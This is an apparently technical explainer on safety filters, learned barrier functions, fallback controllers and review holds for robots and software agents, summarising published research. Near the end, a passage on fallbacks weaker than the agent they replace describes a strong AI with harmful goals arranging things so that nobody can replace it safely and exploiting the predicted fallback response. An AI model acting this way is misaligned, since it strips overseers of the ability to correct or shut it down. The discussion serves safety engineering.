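A burning landing pad has the same position and shape as one that is not burning, so AESOP's constraints on position and speed could not exclude it. For the filter to exclude the pad, the designer first has to express the hazard in terms the filter can calculate with, such as an area the drone must not enter.

Kim, Fradi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Semantic Safety*, do this for objects that are about to move. One of their examples is a loose ceiling fixture above a clear floor. A filter that considers only present obstacles would let a robot walk underneath. Their system works in four steps:

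1. A vision-language model, which interprets images as well as text, looks at a short video. It identifies the object, whether it is coming loose, how it will move and when, for example that it will fall within the next 8 s.
2. A motion model calculates where the object would be for up to 17 different moments of detachment.
3. Conformal prediction enlarges the predicted area by an amount that covers the errors in past examples.
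4. A backup barrier filter checks that the robot could still brake and remain outside this area at each future time.

In one simulated run, the robot began to brake 2.9 s before the fixture came loose, waited, then walked round the debris. Without the prediction, it kept walking and the fixture hit it.

Kim and colleagues tested five methods on a simulated four-legged robot, running 150 episodes with each. The hazards were falling fixtures, stacks of blocks struck by a ball, and toppling dominoes.

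| Method | Episodes without a collision |
|---|---|
| Barrier filter, present obstacles only | 20.0% |
| OmniVLA, a learned navigation policy | 37.3% |
| Backup barrier filter, present obstacles only | 43.3% |
| Predictive Semantic Safety without the conformal margin | 98.7% |
| Predictive Semantic Safety | 99.3% |

The large difference shows the value of predicting the event. The two filters limited to present obstacles added an object to their map only once its lowest point was within 0.55 m of the floor, so they had almost no time to react to a falling fixture. The conformal margin prevented only one further collision in 150 episodes, too few to show that it helps. An episode also counted as safe if the robot stopped and never reached its goal.

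The certificate is narrower than the success rate suggests. With probability of at least 95%, every listed object stays within its predicted area at every listed time. This holds on average over scenes like the 1,000 calibration examples, so it does not give a 95% assurance for any particular scene. The filter can then preserve a braking manoeuvre that avoids those areas, if one exists when the prediction arrives. Several things remain outside the certificate:

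- **Unlisted objects.** Someone has to specify the objects independently of the model's prediction. If nobody lists the fixture, no margin covers it.
- **The robot's own effects.** The method assumes that the object's motion does not depend on what the robot does, so it does not cover a robot that knocks over the stack itself.
- **The time between checks.** Conformal prediction covers a finite list of moments, and an object could leave its predicted area between them.
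- **The robot's body.** The filter treats the robot as a point with limited acceleration. Whether its legs can follow the commands needs a separate proof.

The predictions also expire, 8 s after the observation for the fixture and 2.5 s after it for the blocks and dominoes. A prediction that takes longer to compute therefore has less time left when it arrives. If a new prediction fails the checks, the filter keeps using the old one until it expires. If no valid prediction remains, the robot makes an emergency response, which has no certificate. During a longer review, the robot therefore needs to keep receiving new valid predictions or wait somewhere the hazard can't reach.

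This would not be enough for a burning landing pad, because fire has no fixed radius and its heat and smoke can make a place dangerous before the flames arrive. Kim and colleagues mention a growing fire as motivation, but their experiments contain only solid objects. To certify a landing near a fire, the model would have to include the fire and a limit on how fast it spreads. Otherwise, the drone's safety depends on the reviewer recognising the fire.

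## Learned barrier functions and how far they can be verified

A safety filter needs a barrier function h, but few machines have a one-line formula like the car's, and neither reachability grids nor searches among polynomials work well with many state variables. Engineers therefore train neural networks to compute h. A network needs no grid and can represent complicated shapes, but training makes it only approximately right, and the safety proof requires the barrier condition to hold in every state of the set. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) describes checking that condition as the method's main computational bottleneck.

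### Training on three conditions

A training program draws random states, sorts them into safe and unsafe ones, and computes a loss, which is a number that grows with the network's errors. It then adjusts the network slightly to reduce the loss, and repeats this many times. Vertovec and colleagues use smoothed versions of these three terms, where δ is a small margin:

- **Safe states:** max(0, δ − h), which is zero once h is at least δ.
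- **Unsafe states:** max(0, h + δ), which is zero once h is at most −δ.
- **Rate condition:** max(0, −ḣ − γh), where ḣ is the highest rate of change that any available command can achieve. This is zero if some command satisfies the barrier condition.

The rate term rules out the plain distance, h = d, which separates safe states from unsafe ones perfectly but ignores the stopping distance. For a car at 15 m/s with 20 m left and γ = 0.5, the rate term is 5 under h = d and zero under the correct function, h = d − v²/2b.

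The terms can also conflict. A car 10 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s has not hit anything yet, so the first term pushes h above zero. But the car can no longer stop, so every valid h is negative in that state. Training ends in a compromise, and the total loss can be low even though the rate condition fails in some states. Vertovec and colleagues phase in the rate term only after the network has learned to separate safe from unsafe states, and they call learning a candidate "somewhat heuristic".

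### Learning the reachability equation

A network can also approximate the value function from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability. Let V(x, t) be the smallest safety margin φ that the system will meet between time t and the end of a horizon T if it uses the best possible commands. V can never exceed the present margin. While it is below the present margin, the worst moment still lies ahead, so V stays constant along the best path. One equation expresses both facts:

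min { V̇, φ − V } = 0

Here V̇ is the highest rate at which any command can change V. At the end of the horizon, V = φ. If T is long enough for the car to stop, V is the familiar d − v²/2b.

*Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction* (Lin and Bansal, 2023) uses DeepReach, a tool that trains a network to satisfy this equation. DeepReach picks random states and times, and its loss measures how far the left-hand side is from zero. Training needs no recorded data, and the memory required depends on how complicated V is rather than on the size of a grid. Lin and Bansal apply DeepReach to three cars that must avoid each other. Each car has two position coordinates and a heading, which makes nine state variables in total, too many for a grid.

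### Errors between the samples

Neither kind of loss proves anything about states that the program did not sample. Suppose the rate condition fails in a region one tenth as wide as the range of each state variable. With two variables, the region covers 1% of all states, and training will almost certainly sample it. With eight variables, it covers one state in 100 million, and a million random samples would have a 99% chance of missing it.

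The system may reach the region much sooner, because a filter lets a nominal controller push the machine along the edge of the set for minutes, as the test pilot did in the X-62. If no command can stop h from falling on some short stretch of that edge, the machine can slide along to that stretch and leave the set.

An error in h also causes an error in the estimated time left for review. For a car at constant speed, the switching deadline is h/v, so a network that overestimates h by 3 m at 15 m/s adds 0.2 s to the deadline. If the car waits until this deadline to brake, it hits the obstacle at 6 m/s. An underestimate of 3 m only makes the car brake early.

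A small average error is weak evidence of safety, because most samples lie far from the edge of the safe set, where errors are harmless. *HJ-Gauss* (2026), which presents a sampling method for reachability, instead bounds the total error by some number E and leaves every state with a value between −E and E undecided. With a stated probability, no unsafe state outside this band is labeled "safe". A monitor could treat the undecided states as unsafe.

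### Counterexamples as training data

A program can also search systematically for states where the conditions fail. In *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020), training alternates with a satisfiability solver, which reasons about formulas over a continuous range of states instead of testing points:

1. The network trains on a set of sampled states.
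2. The solver searches the whole range for a state that violates a barrier condition.
3. If it finds one, the program adds that state and a cloud of random points around it to the training set, because the violation probably extends to its neighbours. Training then resumes.
4. If the solver proves that no violation exists, the network is a valid barrier function for the model.

One of the solvers, dReal, works to a small numerical tolerance. Its result is reliable when it finds no violation, but a violation it finds may be a false alarm. A false alarm leads to more training but does not cause an invalid barrier function to be accepted.

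The loop may never finish, since repairing one violation can create another. *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)* (2025) applies the same loop to learned reachability values. The solver proves that the network satisfies the reachability equation to within a stated error at every state and time, and the method converts that error into sets that reliably enclose the dangerous states. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) uses the loop for a machine whose equations are unknown, after deriving a model from one recorded trajectory. It relaxes the barrier condition by considering several steps at a time, which yields certificates where the usual condition fails, but the solver still scales poorly.

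### Proofs that cover a whole region

Bound propagation is a faster way to check a trained network. If an input lies between 1 and 2 and the network multiplies it by −3, the result must lie between −6 and −3. A program can carry such bounds through every layer to obtain limits on h for a whole region of states at once. Vertovec and colleagues use sloping lines as bounds, which are tighter than fixed intervals, and extend the method to the slopes of h, which are needed to check the rate condition. They combine the resulting bounds with bounds on the equations of motion.

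For each region, the program works out the worst possible value of the rate condition. If even this value is acceptable, the whole region passes. If the best possible value is unacceptable, the network is not a valid barrier function. Otherwise the bounds are too loose to decide, and the program splits the region in two and tries again. Vertovec and colleagues verified six networks in this way, for systems with two to four state variables:

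| Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions examined | Bound propagation | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applied |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applied |

Bound propagation was more than 300 times faster in both cases that dReal completed. It ran on a graphics card with only 6 GB of memory, so newer hardware would cut its run times. But networks of the same size took from under 2 s to 36 minutes, depending on how finely the program had to divide the states. Faster hardware cannot offset finer division for long, because halving the width of every region multiplies the number of regions by 4 with two state variables, by 16 with four and by 256 with eight.

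*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) builds the bounds into the training. The loss measures the worst output over sets of states instead of the output at sampled points, so a loss of zero proves that the certificate is valid. On a linear system with eight state variables, the method took 1.0 s on average. FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and running a solver, needed 47.7 s and an average of 17 rounds, and it succeeded in eight of ten runs. The new method also verified a system with nine variables in 1.1 s.

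The paper, which was under review in May 2026, reports success in every run on all 13 test systems, but it used network designs chosen to suit each system. On a linear system with four variables, other designs succeeded in only 30 to 90% of runs. The networks in that comparison have only five to ten neurons per layer. A system with two variables and an exponential term took 19 s, so the number of variables does not determine the difficulty. The method assumes that the controller is fixed. It can therefore prove that a given backup policy keeps the system in an invariant set, but a filter depends on whether a suitable command exists in each state.

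Monotone systems, whose motion preserves an order between states, avoid the growth with dimension. The car is an example if we count a smaller gap and a higher speed as "worse". Of two cars that receive the same commands, the one that starts closer and faster stays at least as close and as fast. For a monotone system, a program needs to test only the extreme corners of a box of states to check the whole box. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) used this property to certify a network of oscillators with 13,659 state variables in 787 s. They also certified a model of a motorway with 1,000 state variables, where more traffic now means more traffic later.

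The unsafe set has to follow the same order, so that any state worse than an unsafe one is also unsafe. This holds for traffic density above a limit, but not for a drone that can pass a pole on either side. If the number of boxes stays fixed, as the theorem assumes, the number of simulator queries grows only in proportion to the number of variables. Without the monotone structure, a counterexample method failed to converge within 12 hours on one family of test systems once the systems had three variables. Such results depend heavily on the chosen system. In Kranzlmüller and colleagues' tests, FOSSIL verified a system with nine variables in 1.6 s.

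All of these proofs concern equations or a simulator, so they protect a real machine only as far as the model matches it.

### What random trials can support

The number of trials that sampling needs for a given failure rate does not depend on the number of state variables. In Lin and Bansal's method, each trial starts in a random state that the network classifies as safe and simulates the learned safety controller for T seconds. The trial fails if the system enters an unsafe state.

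Suppose that 10,000 independent trials produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000. Setting it equal to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10,000) ≈ 0.0003

The trials support a failure rate below 0.0003 with 95% confidence, because at any higher rate the chance of seeing no failures would be less than 5%. That still permits about 300 failures in a million waits. To support a limit of one in a million, the designer needs about three million trials without a failure. At 10 s each, these trials would take 347 days of continuous running on a real machine. Designers therefore run them in simulation, so the result again depends on the assumption that the model is accurate.

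Lin and Bansal also allow some trials to fail. If k of N trials fail, the upper limit is the failure rate at which the probability of k or fewer failures equals the designer's chosen chance of error. At 95% confidence, one failure in 10,000 trials raises the limit from 300 to about 470 in a million. In one test with the three cars, 731 of 3,684,118 trials failed, which supports a limit of 210 in a million with 90% confidence. Raising the accepted limit from 10 to 260 in a million let them enlarge the certified set from 56% to 81% of the states considered.

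Some learned functions fail this test completely. For a simulated rocket that had to land without entering forbidden zones, Lin and Bansal found no set of states that met a limit of 100 in a million. They then retrained the network on simulated outcomes, with 1,000 times as much weight on errors that overstated safety as on errors that understated it. The new network yielded a certified set covering 19% of the states. A network retrained after a failure needs new trials, because it can pass the old ones by having learned from them.

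The limit also applies only to the distribution the trials were drawn from. If all the failures lie in the 1% of the set closest to its edge, an overall failure rate of 0.0003 means a rate of 0.03 near the edge. If the system calls its reviewer mostly when it is near the edge, up to 30,000 of a million waits could fail and still be consistent with 10,000 trials without a failure. The designer should draw the trials from states in which the system would ask for review, but records of those states are scarce before deployment. The trials also cover only T seconds, so a longer review needs a longer simulation or a proof that the system ends in an invariant set.

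Conformal prediction, used earlier to turn recorded vision failures into an alarm threshold, has the same limits. Lin and Bansal prove that it gives the same bound here. In practice, it turns past errors into a safety margin. *CPED-NCBFs* (2025) uses a validation set to estimate how far a learned barrier function violates its conditions, and *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) subtracts an error bound from the learned value. This subtraction shrinks the set and corrects overstated margins, but it leaves the function's slopes unchanged. A filter calculates ḣ from those slopes, so any error in them carries into ḣ.

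*Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) addresses errors in a learned model of the motion. If q is the conformal bound on the model's error, the barrier condition becomes

ḣ ≥ −γh + q × (steepness of h)

For the car at 15 m/s, the steepness of h is √(1 + 2.5²) = 2.7, so with q = 0.1 the condition requires ḣ to be 0.27 m/s higher. On the edge, where h = 0, full braking achieves only ḣ = 0, so the condition can't be met. Adding a margin afterwards can therefore make a valid barrier function invalid, so the designer has to construct h with some braking held in reserve. Even then, the guarantee is statistical and covers only a finite time.

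### Barrier functions inside a learned world

A robot that works from camera images may not have a short list of state variables, so a world model supplies a substitute. Its encoder compresses each image into a list of numbers called a latent, and another part predicts the next latent from the current one and the robot's action. Engineers can then define hazards that have no formula, such as spilling a drink, by training a classifier on examples. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) applies reachability to latents of 544 numbers. An exact solution is infeasible at that size, so engineers have to approximate the value function.

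Even a perfect proof about the latents would cover only the world the model predicts, and would leave the link between the latents and the real machine unproven. The model may predict a latent that differs from the one the next real image produces, or the encoder may give a safe and an unsafe state the same latent.

Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, describe the two margins that would close this gap. One is proportional to the largest error in the predicted latents, a result they credit to Lutkus and colleagues. The other, the fibre defect, is the largest drop in h from a chosen reference state to any other reachable state with the same latent.

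In the car example, this defect can be large if the encoder receives only a single image, which shows the gap but not the speed. A car 20 m from the obstacle then has the same latent at 5 m/s, where h is 17.9 m, as at 20 m/s, where h is −13.3 m. With the slower car as the reference, the defect is 31.2 m, more than the whole gap. A filter that uses only the latent must treat both cars alike, so it either stops the slow car needlessly or lets the fast one crash. Calculating either margin requires the true state, but engineers usually have only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe by their outcome.

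Mootz and colleagues use such labels to compare three designs in a visual navigation task. The first puts a classifier on top of the ordinary world model, the second adds the safety labels to the world model's own training, and the third trains a separate encoder on safety labels alone. The separate encoder rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. Such an encoder can recover information that the world model discarded, but not information missing from the images.

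Learned latent values are also a poor guide to how long a fallback controller can wait. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), a failure classifier tends to produce values that stay almost flat and then jump. A monitor cannot convert such a value into seconds, because there is no useful limit on how fast it falls. If training used only data from the safety policy, the values are also inaccurate for the nominal controller's actions, which the filter has to evaluate.

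Conformal prediction can still bound the filter's mistakes without a correct world model. Mootz and colleagues use recorded hazards to set the threshold so that the filter accepts a new hazardous action with at most a chosen probability, such as 1%. The new hazard must be statistically similar to the recorded ones, and the backup policy must keep the system in the recoverable set after each refusal. The bound applies to one action at a time. If a faulty nominal controller proposed a hazardous action every 0.1 s during a ten-second review, and the filter's errors were independent, the filter could have up to a 63% chance of accepting at least one.

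## Fallback policies that are themselves learned

Engineers can train both the barrier function and the fallback controller. A car's fallback can be a fixed rule to brake fully and stay stopped, but a drone among moving obstacles or a software agent halfway through a purchase has no fallback that simple. A neural network trained on many attempts may recover from states in which a hand-written rule would fail.

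A fallback policy chooses commands, and a separate certificate provides evidence that those commands keep the system safe. A trained policy can still have a sound certificate if a program verifies the network in advance or checks each of its plans while the system runs. Without either check, the designer doesn't know the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the fallback can keep the system safe. For full braking, the designer can calculate this set from the stopping distance, v²/2b, where v is the car's speed and b is its deceleration. For an unverified network that brakes and steers, the designer can only estimate from trials where it succeeds, so the deadline for switching to it is also an estimate. There is also no proof that the network can keep the system safe after the recovery, while the reviewer is still deciding.

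### Late handovers, rare use and shared faults

A trained policy is least reliable in states that were rare in its training, and a handover can begin in such a state. Suppose a network controlled the car from the start of every training run and learned to slow down early. It would seldom have been 20 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s. If a nominal controller hands over the car in that state, the car can still stop with 1.25 m to spare, but only if the network brakes almost as hard as the car allows. Training runs should therefore begin in states where the monitor would hand over control. A new nominal controller may lead to handovers in different states, so engineers would have to repeat the training.

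The handover can also come too late for any policy to recover. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) trained a recovery policy for a simulated car steered by a language model. The policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it steered throughout, but it hardly improved on the car with no fallback when it took over only after a separate monitor raised an alarm. The monitor had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash in the next step, but not actions that make a later crash inevitable.

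Faults in a fallback controller are hard to detect when it is rarely used. If it takes control 20 times in a year and never fails, its failure rate could still be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 handovers without a failure. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan by Google DeepMind researchers for preventing severe harm from advanced AI, suggests periodic drills in which the fallback takes over. Drills provide more handovers, but operators will tend to hold them at convenient moments. A successful drill on an empty road is little evidence that the fallback can handle a handover 20 m from an obstacle.

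The fallback controller may also fail for the same reason as the controller it replaces. *Policy Library CBF* (Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, 2026) simulates a road with a patch of black ice, where friction falls to a quarter of its normal value. The nominal controller and the safety filters use the same friction estimate, which changes only once the car is on the ice. Until then, every filter overestimates how well the car can brake on the ice. If ice cut the braking of the car in the earlier examples from 6 to 1.5 m/s², the car would need 75 m instead of 18.75 m to stop from 15 m/s.

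A language agent and its guardrail can share a base model as well as inputs. Pandya and colleagues built their guardrail from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the same small model used for one of the three agents it protects, and both read a written description of the road. If the description leaves out an obstacle, neither can avoid it. They didn't measure how often the two fail together, but even a partial overlap can make joint failures much more common. If the nominal and fallback controllers each mishandle one situation in 100 and their failures are independent, both fail in one situation in 10,000. If half of the nominal controller's failures have a cause that also makes the fallback fail, both fail in about one in 200.

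### Checking an unproved fallback

Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, show how to use a fallback controller about which nobody has proved anything. The monitor checks what the fallback proposes instead of trusting how it works. At each update:

1. The nominal controller proposes one command.
2. The fallback controller proposes a sequence that starts with this command and continues with a recovery.
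3. The monitor simulates the sequence and accepts it only if it is permanently safe. The system must stay in the safe set throughout, and must also stay there forever if it then keeps repeating the last command.
4. An accepted sequence replaces the one in the monitor's memory. If the monitor rejects the sequence or runs out of time, the old one stays.
5. The system executes the first command in memory and moves on to the next.

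The safety proof works as it does for gatekeeper's stored trajectory. The monitor replaces a permanently safe sequence only with another permanently safe one, so the system always has a safe plan, even if both controllers produce nonsense or nothing.

A second theorem gives the conditions under which the nominal controller always stays in control. Each of its commands must leave a safe continuation available, the fallback controller must find one whenever it exists, and the monitor must recognise it as safe. A trained fallback network will rarely find every safe continuation, so poor training leads to more interventions but not to accidents.

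The proof still needs three things from the designer. The first is an accurate model of the system, including limits on any disturbances. The second is a permanently safe sequence before the first step, because otherwise the monitor has nothing to fall back on. The third is a way to recognise a safe ending, since the monitor can't simulate forever. For a drone, this could be a landing. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a group of fixed-wing aircraft could fly in circles that don't intersect, which would give a person time to intervene.

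In the first experiment, simulated robots start on a circle and cross to the opposite side. The initial safe sequence is to stay at rest. Both controllers plan by numerical optimisation, and the researchers cut the optimisation short to make them unreliable. With seven robots, the fallback controller proposed a path that led to a collision, and the monitor used the stored sequence instead. With 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All 12 robots reached their targets and stayed at least 1.724 units apart, just above the required 1.7.

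A sequence passes the test for a safe ending if the robots' final paths, extended as straight lines in the direction of travel, don't cross. Two robots approaching each other on parallel lines one unit apart would therefore pass, even though they would come closer than 1.7 units. The ending is also unsafe if disturbances continue. Mehmood and colleagues timed a version of the check in which each component of a robot's velocity could change by 0.02 at every step. Over 100 steps, or 30 s, these changes could add up to the robots' top speed of 2. A stored list of commands has no feedback to correct this drift, so repeating a command not to accelerate would not keep the robots apart.

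The second experiment does use a learned fallback, a set of neural networks that compress the lookup table of a collision-avoidance system for pairs of aircraft. The original table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Mehmood and colleagues applied the networks to larger groups of simulated F-16s, all flying towards the centre of a circle. The monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet, three times the limit for a near mid-air collision.

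| Aircraft | Smallest separation, networks alone | Smallest separation with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With four aircraft, the networks were safe but turned the aircraft much further off course than necessary. The test for a safe ending here requires the distance between every pair of aircraft to be growing. This test is sound if the aircraft then fly straight at constant speed, because two aircraft that are moving apart on such courses can't start to approach each other again.

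The results depend on the simulated aircraft behaving exactly as the monitor predicts. A real gust would use up the half-foot margin, so a designer would have to add an allowance for errors to the 1,500 feet. Computing time is also a concern. On a laptop, the simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so it could predict 110 s of flight in the 2 s between updates. If it simulated 15 aircraft one after another, it could predict only about 7 s for each. The crossing takes nearly two minutes, so a large group would need parallel computing or shorter manoeuvres.

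### Many candidates and a short horizon

A single fallback manoeuvre can become useless when conditions change, as braking does on ice. The policy library of Kim and colleagues therefore simulates many candidates in parallel, such as braking, changing lanes or flying in one of 64 directions. The nominal controller is also a candidate.

For each policy, the filter finds the lowest safety margin on its predicted path over the next T seconds. It discards policies with a margin of zero or less and any for which no available command satisfies the barrier condition. From the rest, it selects the policy that leaves the widest range of permitted commands, then changes the nominal command as little as needed to bring it within that range. The selected policy only provides the constraint and doesn't take control. If no policy qualifies, the filter applies the one with the largest margin, but this doesn't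 guarantee safety.

Kim and colleagues distinguish a backup policy, which ends in an invariant set, from a fallback policy in general. For a general fallback policy, the T-second check certifies safety only for those T seconds. For example, a car at 30 m/s that needs 75 m to stop will hit an obstacle 70 m ahead, but it passes a three-second check under full braking because it hasn't reached the obstacle by then.

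If a check succeeds and its prediction is right, a system waiting for a reviewer could follow the fallback policy safely for T seconds. The filter repeats the check with new observations, but a later check may find no safe policy. Only a library of suitable backup policies avoids this, and only while the constraints and the system's behaviour stay the same. Kim and colleagues prove that if each policy also yields a valid barrier function, the selected one remains usable at every later update.

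The paper also proves a condition that guarantees a library contains a safe policy. Suppose some possible policy would keep a margin of at least c for T seconds, and the margin changes by at most K per unit change in the state. The library then contains a safe policy if every possible path is less than c/K away from a path in the library. A narrow escape route therefore needs a finer library than a wide one. The filter doesn't calculate this distance, so the theorem explains why more candidates help but doesn't establish how many are enough.

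Kim and colleagues ran 100 trials in each of four simulated settings. The next table shows the share of trials that failed, including timeouts in the hospital setting. The method in the third column uses the same kind of library but selects the policy that changes the nominal command least.

| Setting | Policy library | Smallest change to the command | Best result with one fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
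| Hospital corridors | 14% | 99% | 86% |
| Icy road at 10 m/s | 0% | 34% | 14% |
| Warehouse drone, 64 directions | 0% | 82% | 68% |
| Drone with a more realistic flight model | 0% | 16% | 1% |

The choice of policy mattered as much as the size of the library. In the hospital, stretchers filled the corridor and moved faster than the robot, so the robot had to enter a side room. A filter that always made the smallest change tended to keep the robot on its route until it was too late. The comparison with a single fallback is less fair in the hospital, because that fallback could only retrace the robot's path and could not outrun a stretcher.

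Even with no failures in 100 trials, the true failure rate could be up to 3%. The team also tested the filter on a small rover among three pedestrians for three minutes and on a drone that avoided virtual obstacles in two flights. The computation was fast enough for real machines, taking about 32 ms per update on the drone, but these tests were too short to establish how safe the filter is.

None of the manoeuvres added in these experiments were learned. However, the filter needs only a simulation of each policy and its derivatives, so an engineer could add a trained network to the library. If the network did badly in a given state and the simulation revealed the problem, the network would fail the check and the filter would choose from the other candidates.

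### Recovery policies for language agents

Most guardrails for language agents classify actions as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones. In a July 2026 conference paper, Pandya and colleagues point out that blocking can itself cause harm, for example if an agent stops steering a moving car. They train a guardrail called ReGuard that also chooses a replacement action.

The designer first defines a margin ℓ that becomes negative when the agent fails. In the driving task it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge, and in the shopping task it is the budget minus the total in the cart. As in reachability analysis, V is the lowest margin that the agent will meet under the best possible choices. The safety value of an action is then

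Q = min { ℓ after the action, V after the action }

An action with a negative Q leads to failure no matter what the agent does next. ReGuard allows an action if its Q is positive and otherwise substitutes a safer one. The same network is therefore both the monitor and the fallback controller, which helps it intervene while its own recovery can still work.

ReGuard only approximates Q, by reinforcement learning in a simulator. The training equation is

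Q = (1 − β)ℓ + β min { ℓ, highest Q at the next step }

with β = 0.99, where ℓ is the margin after the action. The first term makes the learning stable but can hide a distant failure. Suppose the margin stays at 1 m until the car clips an obstacle by 0.1 m. Ten steps earlier, this equation gives a slightly positive Q, even if the collision is already inevitable. Any error in the network comes on top of this.

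In the driving test, the car moves at constant speed on a road with two round obstacles, and the language model chooses whether to steer left, steer right or go straight. The next table shows how each policy did when it steered for the whole run. Some runs ended in neither success nor failure.

| Policy | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy that sees the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
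| Policy trained on that policy's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text, ReGuard did almost as well as a policy with exact information and far better than the general models. It took 66 hours of training on one graphics card, whereas the general models had no training for the task. Newer models with more time to reason might narrow the gap.

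ReGuard's monitor was much weaker than its overall accuracy suggests. It correctly classified 99% of the actions from which ReGuard's recovery would succeed, but it also classified as recoverable 44% of the actions from which recovery would fail. A reviewer can't rely on such a monitor to determine how long the system can wait.

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to protect three language models of different sizes. It intervened only when its monitor raised an alarm, and it achieved the highest success rate with all three. A version of LlamaGuard, retrained for driving, had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended when LlamaGuard blocked an action, whereas a real car would have kept moving.

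In the shopping test, the agent could remove up to five items to bring a cart below $50 before checkout. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without special training. The model ReGuard was built from succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is too small to show much. The test also did not allow the agent to postpone the purchase, which a real shopping agent could do.

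A third test used ReGuard to advise a simulated human driver. Success rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, but the guardrail's prompt included the correct manoeuvre. The test therefore measured how well the guardrail could persuade the driver, not whether it could find a way to recover.

All these claims about ReGuard's performance come from tests with fixed safety rules and a simulator that reported every failure. No theorem covers the trained network. For the shopping task, a runtime check like Black-Box Simplex's could provide a guarantee, because a program can add up the prices and confirm that a proposed series of removals meets the budget. No simulator can predict the consequences as reliably for an agent that negotiates a contract or changes a company's software.

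### A fallback weaker than the agent it replaces

A runtime check can only reject bad recoveries, so the fallback controller must be able to produce good ones. Shah and colleagues consider monitors that replace a suspicious AI system with a less capable one that people trust more. They warn that the stronger system may create a situation that the weaker one can't manage or safely wind down. Stopping may be no better if the stronger system was constantly adjusting a process to keep it stable.

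A strong agent might run a power network with very little spare capacity because it can predict demand and respond within seconds. The network may be safe under its control but not under a slower agent's. In control theory terms, the present state is in the safe set but outside the slower agent's recoverable set. Miller and colleagues' three-state examples had the same problem, but there the designer could at least list the states. Shah and colleagues say it is not clear how to apply such methods in the open-ended settings where people use language models.

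The problem is worse if the strong agent has harmful goals, because it then has an incentive to make sure nobody can replace it without causing damage. Drills can reveal this dependence before an emergency, but Shah and colleagues note that a powerful agent might also predict what the fallback will do. It could then set things up so that the fallback's response achieves the harmful goal. Black-Box Simplex would prevent this only if the monitor's model included that harm among its safety constraints.

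The strong agent could be confined to states that the fallback controller can handle. Before each action, the monitor would check that the fallback could still take over afterwards. Yang and colleagues use this rule, and if the check is sound, it keeps the strong agent out of states that the weaker one can't handle. The weaker agent only has to reach a holding state and stay there until the reviewer answers, so the power network could run with enough spare capacity for a slow agent to disconnect customers in an orderly way.

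The 2026 survey *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* finds that the most credible agent deployments in every field it covers limit the agent's autonomy. Agents for power systems, for instance, rely on conventional solvers, give advice instead of acting directly, or work in isolated environments where operators can undo their actions. The survey does not show that these limits match what a fallback could handle.

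Confining a system to states its fallback can handle reduces performance, and a weak fallback reduces it further. With 50 m to an obstacle, a car whose fallback can brake at 6 m/s² may travel at up to 24 m/s, but the limit drops to 17 m/s if the fallback can brake at only 3 m/s². In Kim and colleagues' tests on an icy road, no method with a single fallback manoeuvre passed at more than 5 m/s, while the method with a library of manoeuvres passed at 10 m/s, the highest speed tested.

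Confinement is most limiting where people want the stronger agent because the weaker one can't cope. For example, if the fallback can safely wind down only small changes to a computer network, confinement rules out the large reorganisation the owner bought the stronger agent for. The owner can improve the fallback or divide the work into stages, keeping the old network running until the fallback has taken over the new one in a drill. Running both networks costs money and takes time, and some tasks, such as defending a network during an attack, may leave no time for stages.

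## Holding a software agent's action for approval

A software agent that works in stages can pause between them to ask a reviewer, but some stopping points are much safer than others. Software has no momentum, so a paused agent stays in the same state. But the data, prices and people around it keep changing, and waiting is safe only if none of these changes can make that state harmful.

### Where an agent can wait

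The closest thing to an invariant set in software is a state in which the agent has prepared an action but not carried it out, and nobody depends on it yet. An email draft, for example, can stay in a folder for a month, and if the reviewer rejects it, the agent can delete it without having to change anything else. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, uses the term "commit boundary" for the last point at which a system can still withhold an effect, which for an email is the moment of sending.

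After the commit boundary, a reviewer can help only if the agent can still undo its action. Suppose an email service delays each message by 30 s so that the sender can recall it. A reviewer who answers within that time can still stop the message, so the end of the delay is a switching deadline. Nobody can recall a message after a customer has read it, so the review has to happen before then.

Waiting can cause harm if the agent stops halfway through a task. Suppose a trading agent buys shares worth €1 million and plans to limit the risk with a second trade, which needs approval. If the share price falls by 2% during the review, the owner loses €20,000.

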